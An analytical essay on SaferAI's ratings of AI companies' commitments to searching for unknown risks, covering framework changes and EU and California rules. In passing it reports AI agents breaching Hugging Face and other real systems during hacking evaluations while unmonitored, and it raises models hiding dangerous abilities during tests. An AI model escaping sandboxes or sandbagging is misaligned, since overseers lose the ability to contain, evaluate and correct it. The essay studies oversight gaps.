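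SaferAI credits some related practices under governance instead, as part of risk culture. NVIDIA interviews its engineers about "early warning signs of risks", and xAI says it may survey employees about important future developments in AI. Either practice could reveal an unknown risk, but neither company promises to test its models for one as a result.

Criterion 1.2 is worth 5 of the 100 points, criterion 1.3.2.2 is worth 0.6, and criterion 3.2.4 is worth 1.25. In total, a little under 7 points go directly to finding new risks and updating the risk models to include them.

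### The mid-2025 ratings

SaferAI had graded five companies on the same criterion in mid-2025. OpenAI scored 3%, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI scored 0%. These scores are included in *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that publishes its own index of AI companies' safety practices.

SaferAI divided the criterion differently then. Internal work still counted for 70%, but SaferAI graded expertise separately from method, which included resources, time and access. OpenAI got 10% for expertise, which made up 30% of the internal part, so it scored 3% on that part. It also got 10% for the resources, time and access it gave to third parties, an item that made up a third of the third-party part, so it scored about 3% on that part too.

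OpenAI's drop to 0% in the later assessment probably reflects a change in SaferAI's criterion rather than a weaker framework. OpenAI had updated its framework in April 2025, before the mid-2025 ratings, so SaferAI seems to have graded the same text twice. SaferAI now grades internal and third-party work separately, and in each case looks first for a commitment to a dedicated process. A passing reference to experts or access may no longer receive any credit.

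Criterion 1.2 has changed slightly since 2025, although Stelling and colleagues say they keep their method fixed so that readers can follow companies over time. Under the 2025 version, companies also earned credit for promising not to interfere with outside testers' findings. SaferAI now grades that promise under the transparency of evaluation results, where all twelve companies scored 0%.

OpenAI's score for classifying known risks rose from 30% to 63%, apparently also without a new framework, so a 3-point change on criterion 1.2 isn't worth much attention. Google DeepMind and xAI published new versions of their frameworks between the two ratings, and both still scored 0% on unknown risks.

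## What the near-zero scores show

SaferAI argues for criterion 1.2 on the grounds that frontier AI companies are trying to build models with abilities that no earlier model had, and that those abilities may bring dangers nobody predicted. A company that tests only for the dangers already on its list will probably miss these, so it has to search for them deliberately and should commit to doing so in its safety framework. Stelling and colleagues warn that a threat may otherwise go undetected until it does harm.

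The scores show only whether companies made that commitment. How much a missing commitment matters depends on whether the rest of the argument holds.

### Dangers nobody predicted

Models have surprised their developers, as GPT-4o did when it copied users' voices. But voice copying is far less dangerous than a biological weapon, and no red team in the exercises described above clearly discovered a new danger on that scale.

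Stelling and colleagues justify the search more by what is at stake than by past discoveries. Aviation and nuclear power became safer as people learned from accidents, but some AI harms could be global or irreversible, which would leave little chance to learn from the first one. If they are right, a search could be worth doing even if it rarely finds anything.

A complete list of dangers is also harder to write for a general-purpose model than for most products. The maker of a medical device can start by stating what the device is for and who will use it, as safety standards expect. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) treats intended and unintended use as an open problem for frontier AI, where the same model might write software for one person and give medical advice to the next. The paper isn't fully independent support for SaferAI, since three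 of its 29 authors work there and two of them also co-wrote the assessment.

OpenAI seems more confident about its list. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) refers to "a limited number of AI capabilities" that could pose new risks of severe harm. That may be true, but a limited number could still include capabilities OpenAI doesn't know about.

### What planned tests miss

A planned test measures only what its designers thought of, but people who read the transcripts may notice more, and sometimes the test goes wrong in an informative way.

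In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. Anthropic then found that its models had also breached real systems during evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had described much of the danger in its framework more than a year earlier, although these breaches look like the sort of surprise SaferAI has in mind. Under cybersecurity, OpenAI warned that a model able to get past monitoring or sandboxing (the barriers that keep it inside a test environment) could undermine the company's ability to track and limit every other risk.

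So the incident is better evidence of weak precautions against a known risk than of a gap in the list. An open-ended red team might have found the route the agents took, but so might somebody who took the existing warning seriously.

Stelling and colleagues also mention that advanced models might hide dangerous abilities during tests. This is a good reason not to rely on planned tests but a weak argument for red teaming, because a model that can fool those tests may also be able to fool a red teamer.

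### Reading and monitoring instead

A company could look for new risks without a red team, by reading the literature or watching for incidents. Reading takes little effort, but hardly anyone outside the company has used a model before its release, so outsiders can't have written about whatever is specific to it. They may have written about similar models, which helps somewhat.

Monitoring can show what millions of users do with a model outside a laboratory, including things that a hundred testers never thought of. But the harm may have begun by the time anyone notices a problem. If a model occasionally imitates a voice, the developer can fix it and apologise, but that would not be enough if the model had helped someone engineer a virus.

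Monitoring also works only where a company has set it up. OpenAI admitted that the model that escaped had never been monitored, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The company has since made a new form of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which requires about 20% more computing. Someone still has to decide what the monitor should flag, and a monitor that flags only listed dangers will miss unlisted ones, just as a planned test does.

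Reading, monitoring and red teaming therefore catch different risks. Nobody seems to know how many severe risks only a red team would catch, so the argument supports some kind of deliberate search more strongly than it supports red teaming in particular. Stelling and colleagues partly concede this by accepting literature review as one possible process.

All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they will accept, and the median score for safeguards against loss of control was 6%. A company that has never decided how much risk is too much will struggle to act on a new danger it discovers. It could reasonably define its risk tolerance before searching for unknown risks, though different people could probably do both at once.

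### Promising to look for the unknown

A company can't say in advance what an open-ended search will find, but it can promise a set number of testers, a length of time and a level of access to the model, and it can require someone to read the results.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) gives examples of possible wording. It is a template written as if by an imaginary developer, and METR notes that it isn't necessarily what METR considers an ideal framework. The developer promises its evaluation teams a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible, enough computing power for long runs, and more time when a method is new or complex. Each team needs members with suitable qualifications, such as three years' work in a relevant field.

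The template also includes a promise of open-ended testing "to discover unexpected behaviors and properties". But this is one line in the summary, and the later list of evaluation types omits it. A developer that copied the template would still have to work out what the testing involved.

The promise is hard to check. An outsider could confirm that fifteen people spent four weeks on the search but would have trouble telling whether they searched well, because a careful team with a safe model and a careless team with a dangerous one may both report nothing. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy provides for outside reviews about once a year of whether the company followed its procedures, but not of whether the results were any good. Such a review could at least establish that a promised search took place. For a stronger check, a company could borrow an idea from *AuditBench* by training a model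 with a strange hidden behaviour and seeing whether its red team finds it.

Companies may also have a legal reason to promise less. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still unclear. A company that promised a four-week search and stopped after two might risk a fine that it would not have faced without the promise, so a cautious lawyer might prefer to keep the search out of the framework. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments can create liability, but they consider this part of the accountability that frameworks are supposed to provide.

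### Commitment and practice

OpenAI had more than 100 outsiders explore GPT-4o and scored 0%, while NVIDIA scored 7% for saying it may test for "emerging risks". The scores therefore don't rank companies by how much exploring they do. Stelling and colleagues mostly distinguish what companies commit to from what they do, but one of their headline findings is that the companies "lack processes for identifying novel risks", which the frameworks alone can't establish.

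They acknowledge the problem in their limitations discussion. A company with good internal practices and sparse documents may score too low, and one that makes detailed promises and ignores them may score too high. Their example of a broken promise comes from xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without a model card (a published summary of a model's abilities and test results), even though its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. Without independent audits, they say, outsiders can't tell which companies' scores are too low or too high.

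Another reason SaferAI left out system cards is that they vary too much in detail to grade consistently, even between models from the same company. This choice greatly affects the results. AI Lab Watch, which also rates AI companies, uses broader evidence and gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas SaferAI puts Meta slightly ahead.

Under criterion 1.2, SaferAI grades only whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good, so a company could score highly for a badly run search. The grading also involves judgement, particularly where the wording is vague, and the difference between 0% and 10% here depends on a phrase or two. SaferAI calls its standard "aspirational", meaning that it reflects what older high-risk industries do rather than what AI companies can easily manage today.

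SaferAI's help with G42's framework doesn't seem to have led to favouritism on this criterion, where G42 scored only 7%. Having an independent group grade the same passages would still be useful.

The missing commitments still matter, because a company that hasn't committed to searching can stop whenever it likes. OpenAI's framework shows that even a written commitment can easily disappear.

### What replaced OpenAI's workstream

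The workstream in OpenAI's Beta framework made someone responsible for looking for new risks, though it wasn't necessarily a promise of open-ended red teaming. The passages that Stelling and colleagues quote don't say that anyone would probe a model.

OpenAI replaced the Beta version in April 2025, advertising "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most" in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The new version replaces the workstream with a "holistic risk assessment". OpenAI draws on its own research and "signals", takes advice from academics, industry bodies and the US government where appropriate, and decides whether a capability presents a real risk of severe harm. If it does, OpenAI may put the capability in one of two groups. Tracked Categories, which have to meet the five criteria, get regular testing and safeguards. OpenAI promises to develop better risk models and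 tests for Research Categories, which don't yet meet the criteria.

The Research Categories are an improvement for risks that somebody has already noticed. A newly discovered danger would often fail the requirement that OpenAI be able to measure it, but OpenAI can now put it in a Research Category while researchers work out how to measure it. OpenAI also promises to review the Tracked Categories periodically, or when it learns something significant.

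OpenAI's framework no longer commits the company to searching for unknown risks. "Signals" might include the results of exploratory red teaming, but OpenAI doesn't say so. The framework mentions red teaming by human experts only as a way to check whether a model has crossed a threshold in a category that OpenAI already tracks.

The bar for severity is also high. OpenAI counts only harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a tester at OpenAI made the hypothetical discovery about home batteries, the resulting blackout would have to do that much harm before the company treated it as a risk under this framework.

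### Newer frameworks

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It has a lower threshold, which includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, so the battery blackout would be more likely to qualify. It also covers harmful manipulation. OpenAI had removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework a year earlier because it didn't fit the definition of severe harm.

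In the new document, OpenAI says it uses "a variety of structured processes" to identify risks and repeats most of its description of the holistic assessment. It analyses risks using sources that include literature reviews, expert advice, monitoring after release and investigations of serious incidents. Any of these could alert it to an unlisted risk. But it only describes evaluations for threats it has already identified, and it doesn't mention open-ended testing in its account of how it identifies and analyses risks.

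In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, after concluding that its Astra model might have reached the framework's highest level of cyber capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that on 1 September the company was still using the existing framework to classify the model. The rewrite would be a natural place to restore the workstream.

Anthropic's score of zero doesn't apply to version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. SaferAI also left out Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, because it considered version 2.2 of the policy more comprehensive. According to Stelling and colleagues, version 3 drops Anthropic's commitment to pause unilaterally, and Anthropic publicly explained the change at length. The change also matters for unknown risks, because Campos and colleagues expect a company to pause if it discovers a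 danger it can't control.

Google DeepMind and xAI both weakened their wording on red teaming in the versions that SaferAI graded. Google DeepMind used to say it would update its safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe enough) through red teaming and changes to its risk models. In version 3.0 it says it may update them if monitoring after release makes this necessary. xAI withdrew a commitment to have outside red teams test its safeguards. It still plans to learn about risks by watching how people use its models, but apparently only risks of kinds already in its framework. Neither company had promised an open-ended search, so these changes didn't affect their scores on criterion 1.2.

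Of the twelve companies, Meta still comes closest to a promise, with its plan to look for new risks after release.

### The EU Code and California's law

Regulators now use safety frameworks too, so a missing commitment could have more serious consequences. In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Companies that sign the Code must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets its criteria for risk management. Developers can also comply with the Act in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

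METR drew its template mainly from the Code's chapter on safety and security, so the line about open-ended testing suggests that the Code calls for something similar, though METR warns that the template may not fully follow the Code. Under the template, the developer also reviews a wide range of possible harms, including threats to critical infrastructure and concentration of power, and adds any that seem serious to the four categories it always assesses. A company that followed the template would have a process for adding new risks to its list and some testing that might find them.

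CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the chapter is about testing models against "a range of foreseeable harms". OpenAI likewise defines the risks in its legal framework as "foreseeable and material". This wording can still cover unknown risks, because a company can fail to foresee something that it could have foreseen with more effort, such as the long-context route to a biological weapon.

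According to Stelling and colleagues, California's SB 53 is mainly about disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish a framework that describes how they manage risk, including risk from models they use only internally. This makes the fines for breaking a framework more important, because the company largely writes the promises that the state can hold it to.

The two systems may also make SaferAI's method less informative about EU signatories. OpenAI describes its *Frontier Governance Framework* as a public summary of the framework it maintains under the EU Code. The full version could contain a commitment to open-ended testing that the summary leaves out, and SaferAI couldn't give credit for it. The AI Office would be better able to check, since the Commission gained the power on 2 August 2026 to request information from developers and access to their models.
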